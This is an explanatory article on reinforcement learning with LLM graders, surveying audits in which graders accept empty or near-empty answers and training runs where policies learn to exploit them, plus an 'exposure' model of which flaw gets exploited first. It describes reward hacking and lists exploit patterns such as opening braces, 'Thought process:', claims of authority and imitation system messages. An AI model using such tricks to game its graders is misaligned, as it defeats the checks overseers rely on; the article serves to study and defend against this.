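# Reward hacking of language-model graders in reinforcement learning, and training on the likelihood of a reference answer instead

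## Training on checked answers, and why language models became the graders

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions with known answers. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, a checker compares that answer with the stored one, and training makes the text that led to accepted answers more likely. The method works well in mathematics and programming, where a short program can do the checking. In chemistry, medicine or law, a correct answer can take many forms, so developers have often used a second language model as the grader. The grader makes mistakes, and training can steer the first model towards the outputs that the grader misjudges. Some researchers have responded by repairing the grader, while others have removed it and reward reasoning according to how probable it makes the stored answer.

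The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores each response with a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. *Tulu 3* kept the RLHF training objective but replaced the reward model with a function that returns a fixed positive number for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model on checked answers alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

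### From a question to an update

The language model being trained is called the policy. Suppose it is asked how long a pump takes to move 900 litres at 5 litres a minute, and the training data has "3 hours" as the reference answer, the one that counts as correct. The policy first writes a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought) and then a final answer. The checker looks at the final answer and returns a reward of 1 or 0.

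Write *x* for the question, *z* for the trace, *y* for the answer and *y\** for the reference. The policy, with adjustable parameters θ, assigns a probability π to every piece of text it could write. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, write the goal of training as

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[R(y;y^*)\big]$$

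This is the average reward over all the traces and answers the policy might produce. Since the reward is 1 or 0, it is also the probability that the policy ends with an answer the checker accepts.

To raise that probability, training needs to know which way to move θ. Nobody can differentiate through the checker, which is just a program that returns a 1 or a 0. The way round this is the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, which turns the gradient of an average into an average of gradients, and sampling can estimate that:

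$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{z,y}\Big[R(y;y^*)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The basic version of this training samples a trace and an answer, then checks the answer. If the reward is 1, it adjusts the parameters slightly to make that trace and answer more likely. If the reward is 0, it leaves the parameters unchanged.

The checker reads only the final answer *y*, but the reward also multiplies the gradient of the trace, so training reinforces mistakes in the reasoning whenever the final answer is right. The formula also contains the checker's verdict *R* but no separate term for whether the answer is actually correct.

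### Comparing answers within a group

The basic update is noisy. On an easy question nearly every sample earns a 1, and the policy gets pushed towards all of them, which teaches it very little. Most recent work therefore uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same question and replaces each raw reward with an advantage, meaning how far that response's reward lies above or below the group's:

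$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token (word fragment) in response *i* gets the same advantage. Training makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The full objective also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drift from an earlier copy of the model. DeepSeek's team sampled 16 responses per question for R1 and 64 in the earlier paper.

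A group of eight is enough to see the arithmetic:

| Answers accepted, out of eight | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.48 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | no update | no update |

Say two of the eight responses to the pump question are right, one ending in "3 hours" and the other in "180 minutes". A perfect checker gives each an advantage of +1.73. If the checker rejects the second one, its advantage is −0.38, so training pushes the policy away from a correct solution. If the checker rejects both, every reward in the group is zero and the question contributes nothing to training. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the division gives 0 instead of failing.) If the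 checker accepts both correct answers and one wrong one, the wrong answer gets the same advantage as the correct ones, +1.29. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, concludes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which the responses mostly agree, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. This is why a lone accepted answer scores +2.65 in the table, while each of four accepted answers scores only +1.00. Some researchers drop the division for this reason, but the policy then learns less from hard questions that it solves only occasionally. A wrongly accepted answer also affects training most on hard questions, since it may be the only accepted answer in its group.

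### Where the rules run out

DeepSeek's mathematics checker was a rule-based verifier, a program that finds the final answer (usually in a box that the prompt asks for) and tests by fixed rules whether it matches the reference. The better verifiers parse formulas and do some algebra, so that 8/5 and 1.6 count as equal. But someone has to write each rule. Matching "3 hours" to "180 minutes" requires the program to handle units, and matching π/4 to 45° requires it to detect that the question was about an angle.

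In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this goes wrong. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to label each answer as right or wrong. On 1,000 examples that two people also labelled, GPT-4o's labels agreed with theirs almost perfectly. The researchers then ran three widely used rule-based verifiers on the strongest model's answers, and repeated the test on a dataset of general science questions.

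Precision, the share of accepted answers that are truly correct, was 99% or higher on all four mathematics sets. Recall, the share of correct answers that the program accepts, was less good:

| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 (harder) | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

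The paper's main figure, an average recall of 86% on mathematics, is for the VERL checker, which mostly compares strings. The other two checkers average 92% to 93%, so either one rejects perhaps one correct mathematics answer in fourteen. In general science, switching checkers doesn't help much, and the three accept about half of the correct answers on average.

Recall also falls as the policy improves. The Hugging Face verifier's recall averaged 92% for the two strongest models in the study and was clearly higher for the weaker ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that a strong policy solves complicated questions that a weak one never gets right, and the rules tend to misjudge the answers to those questions. A checker that seemed adequate at the start of training can therefore limit further progress as the policy improves.

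*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined about 226,000 mathematics answers that one rule-based verifier had marked wrong, and found that 38.5% were correct. This is a share of the rejected answers, so it does not conflict with the much smaller share of correct answers that Huang and colleagues saw rejected. Two language models had to agree before an answer counted as wrongly rejected, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one error. The most common cause of wrongful rejection was ordinary language in the model's answer or the reference answer, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other.

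They also tracked the damage during GRPO training. Early on, the verifier marked all eight responses wrong for half of the questions, while language-model judges did so for 35%. In the 15% of questions where they differed, the policy had found a correct answer but every response received zero reward. The policy therefore loses the training signal from hard questions, which it has the most to learn from.

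Some of this is just careless programming. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four rule-based checkers on rewrites of reference answers that were equivalent by construction, such as the same expression with a full stop after it. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. For the default configuration of one popular library, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures. Real models don't add stray full stops as often as this test does, so the percentages are a poor guide to any particular training run, but they suggest that a good part of the lost recall in mathematics is easy to recover. Better handling of punctuation would not help a program match two differently worded statements about enzymes that mean the same thing.

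A checker with high precision on ordinary answers can still be cheated. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested models on puzzles that ask for a general rule separating eastbound trains from westbound ones. Models trained with RLVR sometimes just listed each train's direction, which satisfies a program that checks only the directions.

A language model handles rewording far more easily than rules do. It can recognise that π/4 and 45° are equal without anyone having written a rule for angles. When Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck every answer the rules had rejected, the trained policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3. A language model whose verdict serves as the reward is called a grader (papers also say "model-based verifier" or "LLM judge"). Its flexibility can also lead it to accept wrong answers. In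 examples from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model recognised equivalent answers that the rules missed, but also gave credit for a set of solutions that was only partly correct.

### What the grader has to compare

Grading is easiest when the answer is short, such as a number, a name, a formula or a phrase, and the grader has a reference answer to compare it with. The grader then only has to decide whether two short strings mean the same thing. Most experiments on graders in RLVR concern this setting. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, trained on about 61,000 questions from many fields, keeping only those with reference answers under seven tokens.

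There is still a reference for a long answer, such as an explanation of a diagnosis, but a good response may share hardly any wording with it. The response can also be partly right and partly wrong, so somebody has to decide how much each part counts.

Other tasks, such as advising a worried patient, have no reference answer, only criteria. For these, developers write a rubric, a list of things that a good response should contain, and the grader scores the response against it. Gupta and Joshi point out that the rubric itself may list the wrong things, which adds a source of error that a better grader cannot remove.

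All three differ from methods that reward a policy for its own confidence or for agreeing with the majority of its own samples. Those methods use no reference and no outside criteria, so the reward cannot correct a policy that is consistently wrong. In one majority-vote run in the survey, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. The likelihood reward can look similar because it scores a trace by the probability the policy then gives to a stored reference answer, but that answer comes from outside the policy.

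### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while performance on the intended task stalls or falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. It proves that, when any stochastic policy is allowed, two reward functions meet this condition only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives no training signal. So nearly any imperfect checker is hackable in principle, though the theorem does not show whether a given training run will find the hack.

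The classic measurements come from RLHF, before RLVR had a name. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could not afford to ask people about every response, so they let one large reward model play the part of the human. Its scores counted as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimized policies against the smaller models while watching the true score. The true score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score went on rising. For reinforcement learning the curve fitted

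$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it started, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. The early gain comes from α. The β term grows with distance and eventually wins, with the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger reward models and more comparison data both gave better true scores. A penalty on drifting away from the starting policy did not: in their setup it worked like stopping early, and reached no better trade-off.

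Gains grow slowly with more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the gain that grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The paper's experiments fitted this limit closely. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by at most about 40%.

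DeepSeek's researchers chose rules for R1 partly to avoid this kind of failure. They wrote that neural reward models are prone to hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates training. They did use reward models for general requests, where they had no rules, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because using them for longer risked hacking.

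### Three complaints about graders

Zhou and colleagues proposed VeriFree, one of the methods that drop the grader. They argue that grading requires a strong language model, that training against a grader means optimizing a learned reward that the policy can hack, and that the grader must stay in memory and answer queries throughout training.

The first complaint is weaker than it sounds, because the grader in the paper's own comparison runs had only 1.5 billion parameters. The data that taught it to grade came from a much stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a strong model is needed to prepare the grader but not during the training run itself. The memory complaint depends on the grader's size relative to the policy's. A 1.5-billion-parameter grader is a modest addition to the paper's largest policy, which has 8 billion parameters, but it is nearly as big as the smallest, which has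 1.7 billion.

The source cited for the complaint about hacking is Gao and colleagues, whose reward models had to predict preferences without a correct answer to compare against. A grader for short answers has the reference answer in its prompt, which makes its job much easier, so one might expect it to be harder to hack.

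## Wrong answers that graders accept

A grader can accept wrong answers even when its prompt includes the reference answer. In audits from 2025 and 2026, researchers gave graders answers with no content, such as a blank space or the words "Thought process:", and some graders marked them correct on most questions. The same graders can be very accurate on ordinary answers.

### One grading call

Suppose the policy answers the pump question with "180 minutes", and the reference is "3 hours". A program extracts the final answer from the policy's response and inserts it, along with the question and the reference, into a fixed prompt for judging whether the two answers are equivalent. The grader continues the text with a verdict, sometimes after some reasoning. A parser searches this output for an agreed phrase, such as "Final Decision: Yes", and assigns a reward of 1 for "Yes" or 0 for "No".

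Developers extract and score answers differently. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) send the grader the contents of the last non-empty box, or the last 1,000 characters if the response has no box, and they treat an unreadable verdict as a rejection. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a reward of −0.5 when the program finds no final answer, so a response that consists only of an opening phrase should lose reward even if the grader would have accepted it. A stray symbol inside a box would still pass this check. They also subtract up to 0.5 from the reward for an accepted answer if its length differs from the reference answer's.

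The grader receives the developer's instructions and the policy's answer as one text, separated only by layout. The wording of an answer can therefore affect the verdict even when the answer is wrong or missing.

### Two purpose-built graders

To avoid the cost of querying a large general model throughout reinforcement learning, Ma and colleagues trained a grader with 1.5 billion parameters, called General-Verifier. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, and trained it to write out its reasoning and then a true-or-false verdict. For the training data, they collected about 230,000 questions from the web in mathematics, physics, finance and other subjects. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote eight candidate solutions to each question, and the grader learned from Gemini's judgements of its own answers.

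On 50,000 answers that Gemini had marked correct, General-Verifier agreed with Gemini 78.7% of the time, and a rule-based verifier agreed 22.2% of the time. The test included no answers that Gemini had marked wrong, so it measured only recall, and a grader that accepted everything would score 100%.

*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a grader for scoring finished models on benchmarks, which other researchers later tried in training. Chen, Yu and colleagues collected answers from 19 language models on 24 benchmarks and set some of the models and benchmarks aside for testing. GPT-4o labelled every answer twice, with two different prompts. People then checked all the test sets, but only the harder mathematics and the answers with conflicting labels in the training set. Adding rewritten versions of many answers, such as equivalent formulas and differently phrased final sentences,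 brought the training set to 43,204 examples. The team trained 14 versions of the grader, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest correctly graded 95.5% of answers to benchmarks it had never seen, close to GPT-4o's 96.2%, though it did clearly worse than GPT-4o on the mathematics benchmarks.

Huang and colleagues call General-Verifier generative because it writes reasoning before its verdict, and xVerify discriminative because it outputs only "Correct" or "Incorrect". *Generative Verifiers* (2024) uses a broader definition, under which any language model that gives its verdict as a word is generative, even if it writes no reasoning first. In its tests, generative verifiers were better than discriminative ones at recognising correct solutions, and reasoning before the verdict helped further. When a reasoning verifier chose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions, the share of school arithmetic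 problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. The verifiers in those tests judged genuine attempts at a solution, with no reference answer in the prompt.

### Ten near-empty responses

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) began the audit in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after one of their own training runs collapsed into stock openings that the grader kept accepting. They chose ten responses, four of which were a blank space or a punctuation mark. The other six introduce a solution without giving one: "Thought process:", a sentence about working step by step, and the word "Solution" in four languages.

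They submitted each of the ten responses in reply to about 18,000 questions from five test sets. GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (harder secondary-school problems) and past AIME papers covered mathematics, while Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning covered many fields. None of the responses contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The general-purpose models all received the same prompt, which included an instruction to output NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

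| Grader | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Response and test set with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | opening phrases, GSM8K and AIME |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | opening phrase, GSM8K |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | opening phrase, MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | opening phrase, AIME |
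| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | opening phrase, GSM8K |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | blank space, NaturalReasoning |

Even the strongest models in the audit, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, performed badly in some cases. Claude accepted 0.7% of the empty responses on Multi-subject RLVR but 28% on AIME problems. General-Verifier's errors came almost entirely from two responses. Depending on the test set, it accepted the blank space on 27% to 67% of questions and "Thought process:" on 17% to 87%. It accepted each of the other eight on at most 8.3% of questions in any set. Multi-sub RM, the most robust grader in the table, is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on 160,000 labelled answers.

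### Thirteen kinds of bad answer

Huang and colleagues tried a wider range of bad answers, but only on mathematics problems. They defined 13 types of bad answer and, for each of 471 problems, drew one answer of each type at random. Some types have no content, such as stray symbols or a thousand random characters. Others are claims that the answer is correct, made in a single word, with an assertion of authority or with a mock explanation that contains no working. Still others imitate the grader's instructions or its verdict, or wrap a verdict in markup or unusual lettering.

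General-Verifier accepted 7.7% of these answers overall. It accepted the mock explanations on 28.5% of problems, the claims of authority on 22.1% and the random characters on 18.1%. The version of xVerify with 0.5 billion parameters accepted 0.1% on average and the version with 3 billion accepted 0.4%, and neither went above 1.1% on any type of answer.

The team also fine-tuned their own grader. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and had it judge real answers to about 1,000 questions several times. They then trained it on the roughly 20,000 judgements that matched GPT-4o's. On answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But its average acceptance rate for the 13 types of bad answer also rose, from 12.3% to 18.8%. The largest increase was for imitation system messages, from 1.7% to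 32.5%, while acceptance of random characters fell by half.

The grader became both more accurate and more fragile after fine-tuning, but some of the added fragility may come from the prompt. In their evaluations, Huang and colleagues left the question out of the prompt for untrained graders and included it for trained ones, and only the prompt without the question has an instruction to reject nonsense. Fine-tuning also doesn't always make a grader more fragile, since Multi-sub RM accepted far fewer empty responses than the model it was fine-tuned from.

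### Grader size and the question in the prompt

The two audits seem to disagree about whether larger models are better graders. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. False positives were rarest in the smallest model, rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model is still useless as a grader, because its verdicts on ordinary answers barely agreed with people's. Huang and colleagues found that larger models in the same family mostly did better, with average false-positive rates of 6.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, 3.7% at 7 billion and 1.2% at 72 billion. Qwen2.5-72B was among the worst graders in Zhao and colleagues' audit, at 66.8%, but among the best in Huang and colleagues'.

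Most of this gap probably comes from the prompt. Zhao and colleagues repeated their test on two graders with the question removed, which is how the untrained graders in the other audit worked:

| Test set | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
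| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

When the grader isn't shown the question, the large model's false-positive rates on mathematics are close to the 1.2% in the other audit, and the smaller model no longer does better. On NaturalReasoning, whose questions are open-ended, the large model still accepted half of the empty responses. A grader also needs the question to judge some answers correctly, as with π/4 and 45°. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the question out for mathematics and advise caution elsewhere.

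Even in mathematics, leaving the question out of the grader's prompt doesn't guarantee that the grader will reject wrong answers. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 fixed answers, each of a different type, on the same 471 problems. Without the question in its prompt, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model released in 2026, accepted a single opening brace on 84.7% of the problems. It accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% and almost never accepted the others. In the same test with the same prompt, Qwen3.8-27B, another 2026 model from the same developer, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems and a one-word verdict on 0.4%. It never accepted the other twelve answers, including the brace. A developer therefore can't infer a grader's robustness from its release date, its maker or a related model's test results.

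Averages can hide a serious flaw. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted the 14 answers only about 6% of the time on average. Qwen2.5-7B accepted stray symbols on 8.3% of problems when Huang and colleagues varied the symbol, but on 69% when Lyu and colleagues used only the brace. Across the graders in the later audit, the acceptance rate for a single answer differed from the average for its type by up to 67 percentage points.

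### Why a grader might accept an empty answer

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large graders solve the question themselves, compare that solution with the reference, and so approve the reference instead of the policy's answer. They saw Claude 4 do this occasionally. The steep fall in false positives when the question is removed is consistent with this explanation, but they present it as a hypothesis.

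In another experiment, which allows a further check, they asked four graders to reason step by step and took the majority verdict of five attempts. If a grader is solving the questions, it should accept empty responses most often on easy questions.

| Grader | Form of verdict | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | direct | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | after reasoning | 95.5% | 81.0% | 38.1% |
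| Qwen2.5-7B | direct | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | after reasoning | 87.6% | 51.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | direct | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | after reasoning | 96.7% | 82.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | direct | 79.1% | 85.6% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | after reasoning | 77.9% | 42.5% | 7.9% |

With reasoning, all four graders' acceptance rates fall as the problems get harder, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning also raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate on school arithmetic from 12.8% to 87.6%, which is especially suggestive because reasoning gives a small model room to work such problems out. The Llama models' direct verdicts don't fit the hypothesis. Llama 3 8B accepted empty responses on 82% of AIME problems, and it can't have solved nearly that many without writing any working. Claude 4's rates also rise with difficulty, although it is the model in which the researchers saw the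 behaviour. Self-solving may well explain many of the errors graders make after reasoning, but the other errors must have another cause.

Huang and colleagues offer a different account to explain why xVerify is so much harder to mislead than General-Verifier. They suppose that a grader that writes reasoning first produces more text for a bad answer to distort, and that training on bare verdicts teaches a model to ignore superficial features of an answer. In one transcript that illustrates the distortion, the reference was 0.3 and the policy's answer was a single opening brace. The grader's reasoning described the answer as a set containing 0.3 and treated a set with one number as equivalent to that number, so the grader accepted the answer.

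Limiting a grader to a bare verdict doesn't make it robust. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B and the two Llama models could output only YES or NO, and they did worst. Adding reasoning and a majority vote lowered the average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted wrong answers from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

The account better fits models fine-tuned as graders. xVerify and Multi-sub RM give only a verdict and are robust, whereas General-Verifier and the grader that Huang and colleagues trained write out their reasoning and are not. But these four also differ in their starting models, training data and prompts. Neither audit trained the same model on the same labels in both formats, so the effect of the output format is still a conjecture.

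### Accuracy and robustness

Lyu and colleagues measured the accuracy of six graders on 1,000 ordinary answers from their policy, half of them right and half wrong. The table sets those figures beside the average acceptance of the 13 bad types in the earlier audit:

| Grader | Accuracy on ordinary answers (Lyu and colleagues) | Bad answers accepted (Huang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 93.3% | 12.3% |
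| The grader fine-tuned from it | 97.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 96.7% | 23.7% |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 98.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.7% | 3.7% |
| General-Verifier | 98.8% | 7.7% |

The accuracies of the three most accurate graders are within 0.3 percentage points of one another, and a developer choosing by accuracy would pick the least robust of the three. Qwen2.5-7B judged 98.7% of ordinary answers correctly but accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer to 86% of the problems.

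General-Verifier looks far less accurate in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. It scored 67.7% on VerifyBench, a public collection of answers with human labels, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 94.3%. The low score may be because Ma and colleagues trained General-Verifier on short extracted answers, whereas the prompt in these tests has a slot for the policy's whole response. Accuracy is again a poor guide to how easily a grader is fooled, since Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses about seven times as often as General-Verifier did.

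An accuracy test misses these flaws because a policy that hasn't yet been trained against the grader almost never writes such answers. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 responses from their starting policy, and only 19 belonged to any of the 14 types. A random test set of 1,000 such responses would most likely contain none.

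## How training finds a grader's flaw

Reinforcement learning samples far more answers from the policy than an accuracy test does. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the policy generated 256 responses per training step, or 76,800 over a run. If one of them is empty and the grader accepts it, the update treats it like a correct solution.

Suppose the policy samples eight responses to a hard question. Seven are real attempts that end in a wrong number, and the eighth stops after "Thought process:". The grader rejects the seven and accepts the eighth. GRPO then gives the empty response an advantage of +2.65 and each real attempt −0.38, so the update makes the empty response more likely and the real attempts less likely. Because the same parameters produce the answers to every question, the phrase also becomes slightly more common on other questions. At the next step, the policy samples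 it more often, the grader accepts more copies, and the updates raise its probability further.

Eventually, most groups consist almost entirely of responses that exploit the flaw. When the grader accepts all eight responses in a group, every advantage is zero, so the group does not push the policy back towards solving the problem. By then, the measured reward is close to its maximum.

### Training runs that collapsed

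Huang and colleagues saw this happen with their own fine-tuned grader. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, trained on batches of 1,024 questions with eight responses to each. The grader again received only the answers that the rules had rejected, but this doesn't protect against empty answers, because they fail the rules and go on to the grader.

At each checkpoint, the researchers also had the policy answer 1,000 training questions and asked GPT-4o to judge the answers. For about 450 iterations, the training reward and GPT-4o's score stayed close. Then the training reward surged, GPT-4o's score later fell steeply, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. Most exploits were either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long run of meaningless text.

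The team found the same hacking when training on a harder mathematics set, where the two scores separated at step 400, and on general science questions, where they separated after about 200 steps. The table gives the best result from each run. The mathematics columns show averages over six benchmarks, and the science column shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions.

| Checker during training | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 (harder) | General science |
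|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then untuned 1.5-billion-parameter grader | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules, then General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned grader | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

These results come from the best checkpoints, so they exclude the collapse. Even so, the fine-tuned grader barely improved on the rules on the first dataset and did 3.2 points worse on the second. On science questions, the policy ended up no better than before training.

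The policy never exploited the untuned version of the same grader, even though that version accepted single symbols and random characters more than a fifth of the time in static tests. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find that grader's flaws.

A training run with Qwen2.5-72B as the grader led Zhao and colleagues to audit graders. During that run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. A sudden drop in length is an easy warning sign to monitor, but checking for it would not catch the other collapse, in which the policy produced long strings of gibberish.

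### Exposure

A static test measures how often a grader accepts a flawed answer, but a policy can't exploit an answer that it never writes. Lyu and colleagues therefore also measured propensity, the share of the starting policy's responses that show a given pattern, and multiplied the two:

$$\text{exposure}=\text{propensity}\times\text{false-positive rate}$$

Suppose a pattern has a propensity of 2% and the grader accepts it 60% of the time. In a step of 256 responses, the policy writes the pattern about five times, and about three of those responses earn a reward (256 × 0.02 × 0.60 ≈ 3.1). The hypothesis was that the policy first exploits the pattern with the highest exposure, because that pattern earns rewards fastest.

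The team's starting model wrote their 14 patterns too rarely to test this. Even a grader that accepted all of them would have rewarded only one instance every 36 steps. The researchers therefore made the patterns more frequent by fine-tuning the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with flawed ones. They trained three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. This changed how often the policy wrote a pattern without changing how often a given grader accepted it.

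Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four graders, two difficulty levels (easy and hard questions) and three versions of the policy. Another nine tested three other graders on hard questions, and the last three were controls without planted patterns. The grader's verdict was the only reward, while a hidden rule-based checker recorded which answers were right. For each pattern, Lyu and colleagues tracked the share of test outputs that showed the pattern and were wrong but that the grader accepted. They counted the pattern as exploited once this share had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

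The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five, it had neither. The grader's accuracy on ordinary answers was worse than chance at distinguishing exploited patterns from the rest.

Exposure may also explain the puzzle in Huang and colleagues' results. Their fine-tuned grader accepts an opening brace on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the untuned model accepts them on 13% and 37%. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both graders, the policy exploited the fine-tuned one in all three runs on hard questions and the untuned one in one run. They also correctly predicted that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's tendency to accept the brace would do no harm in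 one run, because that version of the policy rarely wrote a brace.

The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is far more than a developer would expect to find by accident. The team therefore ran six more tests with only two patterns each, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. They chose the pairs so that one pattern was more common and the other was easier to get past the grader. The table shows one run of each pair:

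| Pattern | Propensity | Accepted | Rewarded per step | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | yes, at step 60 |
| Mock explanation | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | no |
| Opening brace | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | yes, at step 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | no |
| Mock explanation | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | yes, at step 60 |
| Imitation system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | no |

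Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in all six runs. In the first two pairs, the policy exploited the pattern that the grader accepted less often, and in the last pair, it exploited the pattern that it wrote less often.

The timing fits the same account. In the main runs, the winning pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation set in. If it takes a roughly fixed number of rewards, then doubling the exposure should halve the wait, and the fitted curve comes close to that:

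$$t\approx\frac{281}{x^{1.03}}$$

Here *t* is the step at which exploitation begins and *x* is the number of rewarded copies per step at the start. For the example with 3.1 rewarded copies, the curve predicts that exploitation begins at about step 90. In the six two-pattern runs, however, it began at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, so step 60 may be a better estimate.

In the first 24 runs, no pattern with fewer than 1.92 rewarded copies per step took hold. That cut-off then correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with new graders.

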